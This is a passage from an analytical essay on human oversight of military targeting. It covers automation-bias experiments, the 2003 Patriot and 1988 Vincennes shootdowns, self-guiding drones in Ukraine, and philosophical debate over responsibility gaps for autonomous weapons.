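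The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and presents this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. If the advice was correct in about half of the rounds, participants would have had to reject nine in ten correct recommendations to reach 45%. The figure is more plausible if it includes rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

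A third experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), produced much more alarming numbers. Participants saw eight pictures of places in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One of the pictures then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

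In the first of two experiments, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 62%. Their answers were right 72% of the time at first, but only 54% of the time after the robot disagreed. In a small sign of restraint, people who had first seen civilians were less ready to change their minds than people who had first seen enemies.

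Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on real military procedure, so the 58% figure is not an estimate of how often officers give way to software. The contrast with the West Point result is still informative, because the cadets could look at the wings and tail again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the confident advice against. The studies differ in many other ways, but both results fit the view that people resist bad advice better when they can check it against something.

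*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several measures against automatic agreement, starting with a popular one: make people record their own judgment before they see the recommendation. The rule is sensible, but all three experiments already followed it, and Holbrook's participants still gave up most of the first answers that the recommendation contradicted. An analyst in the convoy case could follow the rule by marking the armoured vehicles before the software's boxes appear, but would also need a clear enough picture to defend those first answers.

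### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. According to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery engaged it under the rules for self-defence.

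Commanders wanted another check before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically. Its interceptor searched for a ballistic missile but found and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

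With the new safeguard, the point of commitment became an order that sounded like preparation. When the director gave that order, the answer to the test above changed from no to yes. Commanders had put a person at the critical point, but the director had not decided to attack anything and didn't understand what the order would do, because he or she either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

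The crews' training made such errors more likely. CSET reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics found that training relied on rote drills. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the engagement, and that person approved it against a wrongly identified track. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He adds that the official requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

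The crews also faced a base-rate problem, as in a search for a few tanks among many lorries. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken engagements made up 18% of the 11 engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable, even though they amounted to only about one for every 20,000 flights.

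An operator could have allowed for this only by knowing how often the system misidentified friendly aircraft. That information existed. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that earlier exercises and tests had shown too few positive identifications, and it recommended running the batteries manually. The Defense Science Board also asked for more operator control, along with changes to the software, displays and training.

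### The *Vincennes* and the opposite mistake

The Navy has tended to trust its people over its machines. CSET notes that several sailors normally help identify a radar track on an Aegis ship, and that they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships to carry Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

In CSET's account, Aegis worked correctly that day, identifying the aircraft as civilian and showing it climbing, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected the system's output. CSET suggests more cautiously that the crew never seemed to recognise it. The difference affects the remedy, because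 training people to trust a display more will not help a crew that misreads it.

Either way, the crew had better information than they used and the authority to hold fire. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem to have affected how they read the screen. The case shows that the four conditions are not a guarantee, and that more human judgment does not always mean fewer wrongful deaths. The Navy made a similar mistake in December 2024, when one of its ships shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

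### Freedom to refuse

An officer may have the time, information and training to reject a recommendation and still find it very hard to do so. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army expected crews to react quickly and trust the system. A lieutenant who wrongly held fire could have lost a base full of soldiers. An officer in that position has the formal authority to refuse but needs unusual confidence to use it.

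Repetition can also make people less willing to refuse. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that often halted with an obscure error message until its operator pressed P to proceed. The messages rarely indicated a real fault, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it really malfunctioned, they pressed P again, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. People who approve an AI agent's requests all day can develop the same habit.

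The refusal rate is a rough check on whether people feel able to refuse. If an officer reviews 200 recommendations and a tenth of them are wrong, careful work should produce about 20 refusals. Two refusals would mean that most of the errors got through. Outside an exercise, though, nobody knows how many recommendations were wrong, so a low refusal rate could equally mean that the software is good. Supervisors could find out by adding recommendations they know to be false and counting how many the officer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring both would remove the incentive to agree that most approval screens create by accepting a recommendation with one click but asking for a paragraph to refuse it.

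### The moral crumple zone

An approver can be blamed for a failure even when the approval was empty. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

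In the F-18 case, an Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missile left the launcher. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. He writes that the Army reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews between the two wars.

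The Defense Science Board found fault with communications, the system's operating philosophy, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, so the institution did not blame only the director. But the Board's public summary named no one responsible for those failings, whereas a reprimand goes into an individual officer's file.

Elish's idea describes blame that falls on the wrong person, but the operator closest to the event is sometimes the right person to blame. The officers of the *Vincennes* had a correct display and the power to wait, so holding them accountable does not divert blame from a faulty machine. The tactical director, by contrast, had a false track, a confusing procedure and very little time. An inquiry can tell such cases apart by asking which of the four conditions the approver had, and who was responsible for providing the missing ones.

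### People also shoot at the wrong target

Defenders of autonomy can fairly object that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes his own mistake as an example. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

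No software recommended that attack, and Ramos had most of the advantages an approver could have. He knew his men, understood his weapons and was free to say no. The weakness may have been that his three sources were not independent. Soldiers who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy in a moving shape, so the sources, like sensors with a shared fault, may have confirmed less than they seemed to. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions.

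He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and a figure at a window might be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places such as the open ocean or high altitude. He argues that AI computes probabilities and does not judge intent or context.

His own story makes that argument harder to win on accuracy alone, because human judgment of intent and context failed. Neither his account nor the experiments compare people and machines at the same battlefield task, so they can't show which would make fewer mistakes. If a machine were more accurate in some setting, requiring human approval there would lead to more deaths, and supporters of the requirement would need another reason for it. Ramos's conduct suggests one. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility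 were his, and he could explain what he had heard and why he had believed it. Whether that justifies additional deaths is a hard question, and people who favour approval in every case should acknowledge that it could arise.

### When there is no time to ask

Some attacks happen too fast for anyone to approve a response. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, and the Aegis and Patriot systems can all fire without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. A large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who had to authorise every interceptor. Even Hawley, who has criticised how the Army used Patriot for decades, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in that case.

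The 2003 record supports him. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, and Hawley judged that the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, but luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

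A person can still make a real decision in these cases, but only earlier. The officer who switches a battery to automatic mode may have an hour to consider how many friendly aircraft will pass, how well the identification equipment has been working, and when to switch back. The four conditions then apply to the decision to switch. That decision would have been demanding in 2003, when there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

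A lack of time justifies automatic fire only against threats that are too fast for human approval. Hawley's early studies found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, which usually allow more time and are easier to confuse with friendly ones. Permitting automatic fire at missiles while requiring approval for aircraft would not have saved the Tornado's crew or the F-18's pilot, because that rule relies on the system to tell missiles from aircraft. The Tornado's crew died because the system had classified their jet as a missile, and the F-18's pilot died because the system had detected a missile that wasn't there. Their protection had to come from measures that do not depend on the system's identification, such as the safe return corridors for friendly aircraft that the Defense Science Board recommended afterwards.

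## Terminal guidance after the decision

Terminal guidance is the least controversial of the four stages to automate. By the time it begins, someone has already chosen the target and decided to attack it. A missile that steers itself onto the lead armoured vehicle determines only its flight path. It may also spare bystanders, because it can correct errors that would make an unguided shell miss.

Official positions broadly follow this reasoning. The Pentagon's directive allows homing munitions to count as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that only lock on to a target a person has chosen.

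Drone makers in Ukraine make the same argument. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone. A pilot flies it by hand and picks out a car that an employee is driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor shows that the drone has locked on. The pilot then lets go of the control stick, and the drone flies to the car by itself. It can do this for the last 500 metres of an attack. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the drone's maker, The Fourth Law, told NPR that such systems are "just sort of calculators".

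The argument holds if the weapon hits the object the person chose and the reasons for attacking it still apply at the moment of impact. Both are close to certain when a drone flies for a few seconds towards a tank in an empty field. They become less certain with longer flights, lost radio links and busier surroundings.

### Lock-on before and after launch

With lock-on before launch, the weapon's sensor is already tracking the chosen target when the weapon is launched, and it keeps tracking it throughout the flight. A weapon that locks on after launch flies towards the target's expected location and has to find the target there.

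A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives an example of lock-on after launch. A pilot fires a missile at what they believe is an enemy radar. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the speaker points out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

The Lupynis locks on in mid-air, so "launch" is a slightly misleading word for the dividing line. Accountability depends on whether the weapon has locked onto the target before the person gives up control. The pilot in the test saw the car and the lock before releasing the stick, which for accountability is equivalent to a lock on the ground. But if the drone lost the car behind a barn and picked up a vehicle on the other side, it would be like a missile that has to find its target after launch.

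The Patriot interceptor that destroyed the F-18 in 2003 was also searching for its target after launch.

### Four minutes out of sight

Suppose an operator selects an armoured vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, and the weapon takes four minutes to arrive, with no lock on the vehicle during the flight. By then the vehicle could be anywhere within 2 km of where the operator last saw it, an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. If there are two other vehicles per square kilometre, about 25 of them are also in that area.

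For a vehicle moving at speed *v*, a delay of *t*, and *n* other vehicles per square kilometre:

other vehicles inside the circle = *n* × π × (*v* × *t*)²

Because the delay is squared, doubling it quadruples the number of vehicles. The last column of the table assumes that the weapon searches the whole circle and performs like the detector in the earlier example, which found 95% of targets and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else.

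| Time without a lock | Radius | Area | Other vehicles | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 km | 0.8 km² | 1.6 | 92% |
| 4 minutes | 2 km | 12.6 km² | 25 | 43% |
| 8 minutes | 4 km | 50 km² | 101 | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 628 | 3% |

In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters during the 20-minute delay before the drones arrive. Ten tanks are easier to find than one, but even so, only about 23% of the flags would be right. Even if the reconnaissance crew identified the formation perfectly, very little of that work would still help the drones.

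These figures are pessimistic in some ways. Vehicles usually keep to roads, and one that stays on a single road can be anywhere along a 4 km stretch after four minutes, or 2 km if the operator knows which way it was heading. Few of the 25 other vehicles will look much like an armoured vehicle. But the figures are too optimistic for a town, which has far more than two vehicles per square kilometre. The simplest remedy is for someone still watching the vehicle to send the weapon its current position, which reduces the circle's radius to the distance the vehicle could have travelled since the last update.

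If the weapon receives no updates on the target's position, someone has to decide how far it may search and what it does if it finds nothing. A weapon that may search only within 500 metres of the last known position will come across one or two other vehicles, and will often fail to find the target. One that may keep widening its search will nearly always find something. Whoever sets the search limit decides how much of the choice of target is left to the weapon, much as the commander did by limiting the drone to ten kilometres of road.

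Finding the chosen vehicle again is identification, but striking a different vehicle because it looks similar amounts to a new selection. A match with a target profile cannot distinguish between the two. Under the test for commitment, no person committed to the attack on the different vehicle. The substitution matters less if a person had approved the whole group. In the convoy case, a missile launched at the first armoured vehicle that hit the second would still have hit a target the commander had decided to attack, although the second vehicle might be the one beside the bus.

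Substituting one target for another is most dangerous when the operator chose the original because of how someone was using it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that recognition software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System covers civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. As with the bus in the valley, the case for attacking a minivan usually rests on how someone is using it. For example, an operator may have watched soldiers load it with ammunition. If the weapon loses that minivan and finds another with the same shape, the operator's reason for the attack will not apply to the new target.

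### Parked aircraft

Most of this problem doesn't arise with a stationary target, because the circle of places it could be doesn't grow. The targets in Operation Spiderweb, the best-known case of drones continuing without a signal, were stationary, so it is an easier case than its reputation suggests.

On 1 June 2025, 117 drones attacked four Russian military airfields, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025*. Three days later, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025) reported the service's statement that some drones had lost their signal and continued under AI guidance. They followed a pre-planned route, and the warhead detonated automatically on contact with a specific target, according to the service's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*.

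Vasyl Maliuk, who led the service, said planners had assigned each operator a specific aircraft in advance, Interfax-Ukraine reported. If the drones kept to those assignments, a person had chosen each aircraft before any link failed. A bomber on its stand was probably still there when the drone arrived, and if it had moved, the drone would probably have found another military aircraft or bare concrete.

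Accounts differ on how much the drones did alone. Just Security says they had enough computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, wrote five days after the attack that nobody had substantiated the claims of full autonomy. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops small autonomous drones, inferred from the footage that the drones flew themselves to set points and that operators then steered them onto the aircraft. The drones moved slowly, as a drone does when its pilot has a delayed connection, and they took off at intervals, whereas an autonomous swarm could have launched all at once. Janes also thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets.

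These accounts are compatible if most of the drones had a pilot at the end and a few did not. The security service said "some", which could mean two drones or fifty. The service claims 41 aircraft were hit, or about one for every three drones, while Weaver's minimum confirmed list has 13, or one for every nine. Neither figure separates the drones that lost their signal from the ones that kept it, so the results don't settle how many had no pilot at the end.

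### Ukrainian drones that finish alone

Most attacks in Ukraine are on more difficult targets than parked bombers, and jamming has made it increasingly common for drones to guide themselves over the last stretch of flight. The CSIS study reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones the country built that year.

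By mid-2026 the technique was no longer unusual. RSIS (2026) judged in July that Russian jamming had not kept up with it, because a drone that guides itself needs no link to its operator. In 24 Канал's August news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment described growing use of drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the connection. NPR found in October that dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis, and that Russia was deploying AI-enabled drones too.

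People have generally kept control of the stages before terminal guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted in June of that year that such drones still needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target. A year later, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final part of the flight.

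According to a CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. The gain is much smaller for highly skilled pilots, who succeed 30–50% of the time without help, according to the study. An attack counts as successful if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target, which will probably disable a tank but may miss its weak points.

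Reports conflict on how well these systems hit moving targets. Manufacturers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 km/h. In September 2025, a front-line pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting called it "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground (Euromaidan Press, 2025). The pilot may have used a different product, and the software has had another year to improve. NPR watched the Lupynis lock on to a moving car, but the driver was a colleague who was not trying to escape. The disagreement matters for accountability because a drone can lose a moving vehicle and lock on to another target instead.

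A success rate of 80% also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The other 20% could include both drones that crashed in a field, wasting some money, and drones that drifted onto the wrong vehicle and killed someone no one had chosen as a target.

### When a school bus pulls up

Even if a weapon stays locked on to the right target, circumstances can change before it strikes. Suppose a drone has locked on to a tank at the edge of a village, and a school bus pulls up beside the tank. The tank remains a military objective, but the expected harm to civilians is now much greater. The duty to call off an excessive attack protects the children only if someone notices the bus and can still stop the weapon.

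The drone's software is unlikely to protect bystanders, because it follows the tank, and a bus next to the tank doesn't weaken its lock. Engineers could add a check for nearby people or civilian vehicles, but they would then be deciding in advance how many bystanders are too many, without knowing the military value of the particular tank.

That leaves the operator to stop the attack. If the drone flies at 20 metres a second, an arbitrary but plausible speed, the last 500 metres take 25 seconds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, and a person needs perhaps two more to notice the bus and react. So even with a working link, the operator cannot stop the attack if the bus arrives in the last five seconds or so. Every weapon has a period like this, though a rifle bullet's is much shorter.

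Jamming lengthens the period in which nobody can intervene. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. At the same speed, a drone crosses that distance in 10 to 15 seconds, without contact. Ukrainian software also now typically locks on from 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km at best, according to CSIS. If the link drops immediately after a lock at 2 km, the drone flies unsupervised for 100 seconds.

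A bus at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in 10 seconds and 1.4 km in 100 seconds. An operator who looks around the tank before handing control to terminal guidance can quickly check the area within 140 metres, but a bus 1.4 km away may be behind a hill or in the next village. So "terminal guidance" can describe attacks whose surroundings the operator could check as well as attacks where nobody could have done so.

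The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition made by AeroVironment, has a "wave-off" function that lets operators abort at any time if they spot non-combatants too close to the target, Seapower reported in October 2020. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data connection, according to Just Security, although people piloted them until the final dive.

An option to abort at any time and the ability to continue without a link are each sensible features, but they can't both work at once. An abort command has to reach the weapon, so the operator can abort only while the link holds. When the link fails and the munition carries on, the operator can no longer call off the attack and usually can no longer see the images that would have given a reason to.

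Designers could make the weapon break off whenever it loses contact, but any cheap jammer would then protect a tank, which is the problem self-guidance was meant to solve. A military that lets the weapon continue accepts that some attacks will go ahead after the reasons for them no longer hold. That may be reasonable over a trench line with no civilians for miles, but much less so at the edge of a village. Someone has to make the choice for a particular place and time, and that person can answer for it more than the operator watching a frozen screen can.

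In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 loitering munitions from around the world and found that makers advertise most of them with an abort option and a human in the loop. They warn that human control over particular attacks may still be more nominal than meaningful, but they found too little public information to establish how much control operators really have. They want states to keep a person assessing each attack in real time, and to limit how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate.

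The Switchblade shows how little can be learned from the public figures. An AeroVironment representative told Overt Defense (*AUSA 2025*, 2025) that Ukrainians had launched tens of millions of dollars' worth of Switchblade 600s and believed they had destroyed almost $3 billion of Russian assets. This is a customer's estimate relayed by the seller, and even if it is right, it doesn't include how many munitions lost their link, how often operators used the wave-off, or how often they tried to use it and failed.

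The newer version also changes what the operator does before the final dive. The US Army first ordered it in February 2026, as part of a $186 million purchase announced in AeroVironment's *AV Receives $186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order for Next-Generation Switchblade Systems* (2026). It detects and classifies people, vehicles, aircraft and ships by itself, according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600 Block 2*, and the operator can still wave it off. If the operator picks a target from the software's suggestions, the claim that the machine only carries out a human choice is no stronger than the operator's reasons for accepting the suggestion.

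Investigators of the school bus case would need to know what the operator could see when locking onto the target, when the link dropped, and whether the bus was in view by then. The operator's station can store the video received until the link drops. The explosion destroys anything the drone's camera recorded after that.

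## Moral responsibility when a stage is delegated

Even with a complete record of the strike on the bus, investigators might conclude that everyone had acted reasonably and that a machine had made the fatal choice. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether weapons can create such gaps. If weapons can, the stage where the gap arises would be a natural place to stop delegating.

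### The argument for a gap

The argument dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, compared ordinary machines with machines that learn. The user of an ordinary machine can find out from the manual how it will behave, and so is responsible for the results of using it. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

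Machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses those estimates to steer. The rover then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't send it there, and the programmer wrote a sensible algorithm, but the rover's choice depended on data it had collected since landing. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so their designers have to let them make errors.

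Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. The aircraft identified them correctly, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

Together, the two papers give the following argument:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
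2. Neither the user nor the designer has enough control or foresight over a learning machine's choice in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. So when such a choice causes harm, nobody is responsible.
5. It is wrong to fight with a type of weapon that typically kills without anyone being responsible.

Sparrow supports the second premise by comparing programmers to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and he thinks the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. On the third premise, he argues that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral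 person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would no longer spare anyone. The fifth premise rests on respect for the people killed, whose relatives are entitled to know why they died and who is responsible.

Sparrow doubts that human approval fully solves the problem. He describes a fighter pilot who sees other aircraft as icons that an AI has marked as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible for firing if an icon is wrong. His argument therefore extends to identification as well as commitment. But he thinks weapons that only determine their own trajectory or pursue a target to some limited extent raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons.

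The second premise fits some machines better than others. A classifier that engineers train, test and then freeze doesn't keep learning over the valley. The engineers can measure how often it errs, even if they can't predict a particular error. Matthias didn't think that knowing this rate counted as foresight. In a footnote about computer-controlled lifts, he wrote that a statistic about how well most of them perform is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. His critics mostly base their replies on the opposite view.

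### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the most careful of these replies. He says a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. A commander who orders a weapon to bomb a certain compound controls whether the compound is bombed. A commander who orders the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets doesn't control which target it hits, because in a similar situation it might have hit another or none. But that commander does control whether anyone in the region faces the risk of attack.

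Two examples support the idea that this is enough. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies, but is plainly responsible. In the second, which involves no bad intention, a mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander may deserve no blame but still has to explain the decision. Himmelreich claims only that the commander of an autonomous weapon must likewise answer for having taken the risk. Whether that commander is also to blame depends on the evidence available and how carefully they weighed it.

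Others also emphasize the choice to deploy. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost every case some person is obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for what follows. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) returns to Sparrow's commander, who was free not to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors.

But the size of the risk has to matter, because any weapon might make errors. If that possibility alone were enough, commanders would be answerable for freak accidents as well as near-certain disasters. The detector described earlier wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance is about 10% over the ten kilometres of road in the commander's order, with two civilian vehicles, and above 99.9% over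 the longer road and longer period, with 200. A commander who let the drone fire on every flag in the second case could not excuse the result as bad luck.

This partly reverses Sparrow's reasoning. An unpredictable weapon gives its commander less control over each strike, but it also makes the decision to launch it harder to justify. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point about Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear full responsibility. They see no gap in responsibility, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They compare arming children with letting a learner driver take a car out alone, which is negligent even without any wish to cause harm.

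Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers remains a harder case, because the aircraft acts on a reason that nobody gave it. Himmelreich answers that the commander takes this risk too. That answer is convincing if testers had seen such behaviour or had grounds to look for it. Otherwise, "foreseeable" means little more than "possible", and Himmelreich does not settle how improbable an outcome can be and still count as foreseeable.

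Critics could also attack the third premise, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether punishing a machine could make sense. Retraining or scrapping the drone might prevent another strike on a bus, but it would not give the passengers' relatives anyone who could explain the first strike.

### Deaths that nobody is to blame for

Simpson and Müller accept that some robot killings would leave nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. Their argument starts with a bridge that has a five-tonne limit. If it breaks under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it breaks because the concrete contains too much sand, the engineer is. But if a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys a well-built bridge and kills people, nobody is at fault, because making the bridge strong enough would have wasted money that could do more good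 elsewhere.

They would treat weapons the same way. Public authorities would set a required level of reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone fulfilled these duties, a civilian could still die in a failure that the standard allows.

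Their standard requires the weapon to expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little risk as the technology permits. They compare these civilians to villagers living below a new dam. The dam could collapse and kill some of them, but they are better off overall if floods used to kill more.

The approach is reasonable, but it requires figures about both soldiers and weapons that armies rarely publish. It also limits what an inquiry into one strike could establish. Simpson and Müller illustrate this with the malaria drug mefloquine. If up to one patient in 1,000 may acceptably suffer hallucinations, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show whether the drug meets that standard. Likewise, the deaths on the bus could be an acceptable failure or the first sign of a bad classifier, and investigators would need the weapon's whole record to tell which.

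An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller hold that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it. Even if the software made civilians in general safer, a farmer whose lorry resembles a tank might be in more danger from it than from soldiers, and could fairly object.

Another proposal is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check" for whatever the machines do. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, examines a similar proposal by Taddeo and Blanchard, which would permit autonomous weapons only if someone accepted responsibility beforehand for the kind of actions the weapons take. Sparrow judged it unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for things they couldn't control. Volunteering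 removes some of that unfairness if the volunteer could really have refused. A general who can cancel the programme could refuse, but a lieutenant who signs because the form requires a signature is closer to being in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

More recent work has shifted from blame after the event to duties before it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent and prefer to discuss "control gaps", in which the control an agent exercises falls short of the moral control it should have. They propose a duty of moral control in response. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the concept defective and proposes splitting it into two, one of them covering misaligned control. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the most pressing danger is commanders using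 these systems as a pretext for giving up their own judgment. On that view, a commander who says "the machine decided" may be describing a failure of duty rather than giving an excuse.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known account of the control people ought to keep. It sets two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

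Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates how a system can fail to do this. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that had learned to recognise tanks by the dust they raise could pass every test in a desert and then attack a bus on a dirt road. The drone would be responding to the dust, whereas the commander's reason for attacking is that the vehicle is an enemy tank.

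The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier, sober decision to drink and drive. The two philosophers extend it to cases involving several people and a machine. When a collision-avoidance system takes over from an airline pilot, the pilot has only a split second to react, but had a duty to check beforehand that the system would allow safe flying. The system's designers had a duty to make that check possible.

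A system can fail the tracing condition even if everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a drone's weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders know they will have to answer for the drone but overestimate it because they lack training. Nobody both understands the drone's weaknesses and expects to answer for its actions, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the result a responsibility gap.

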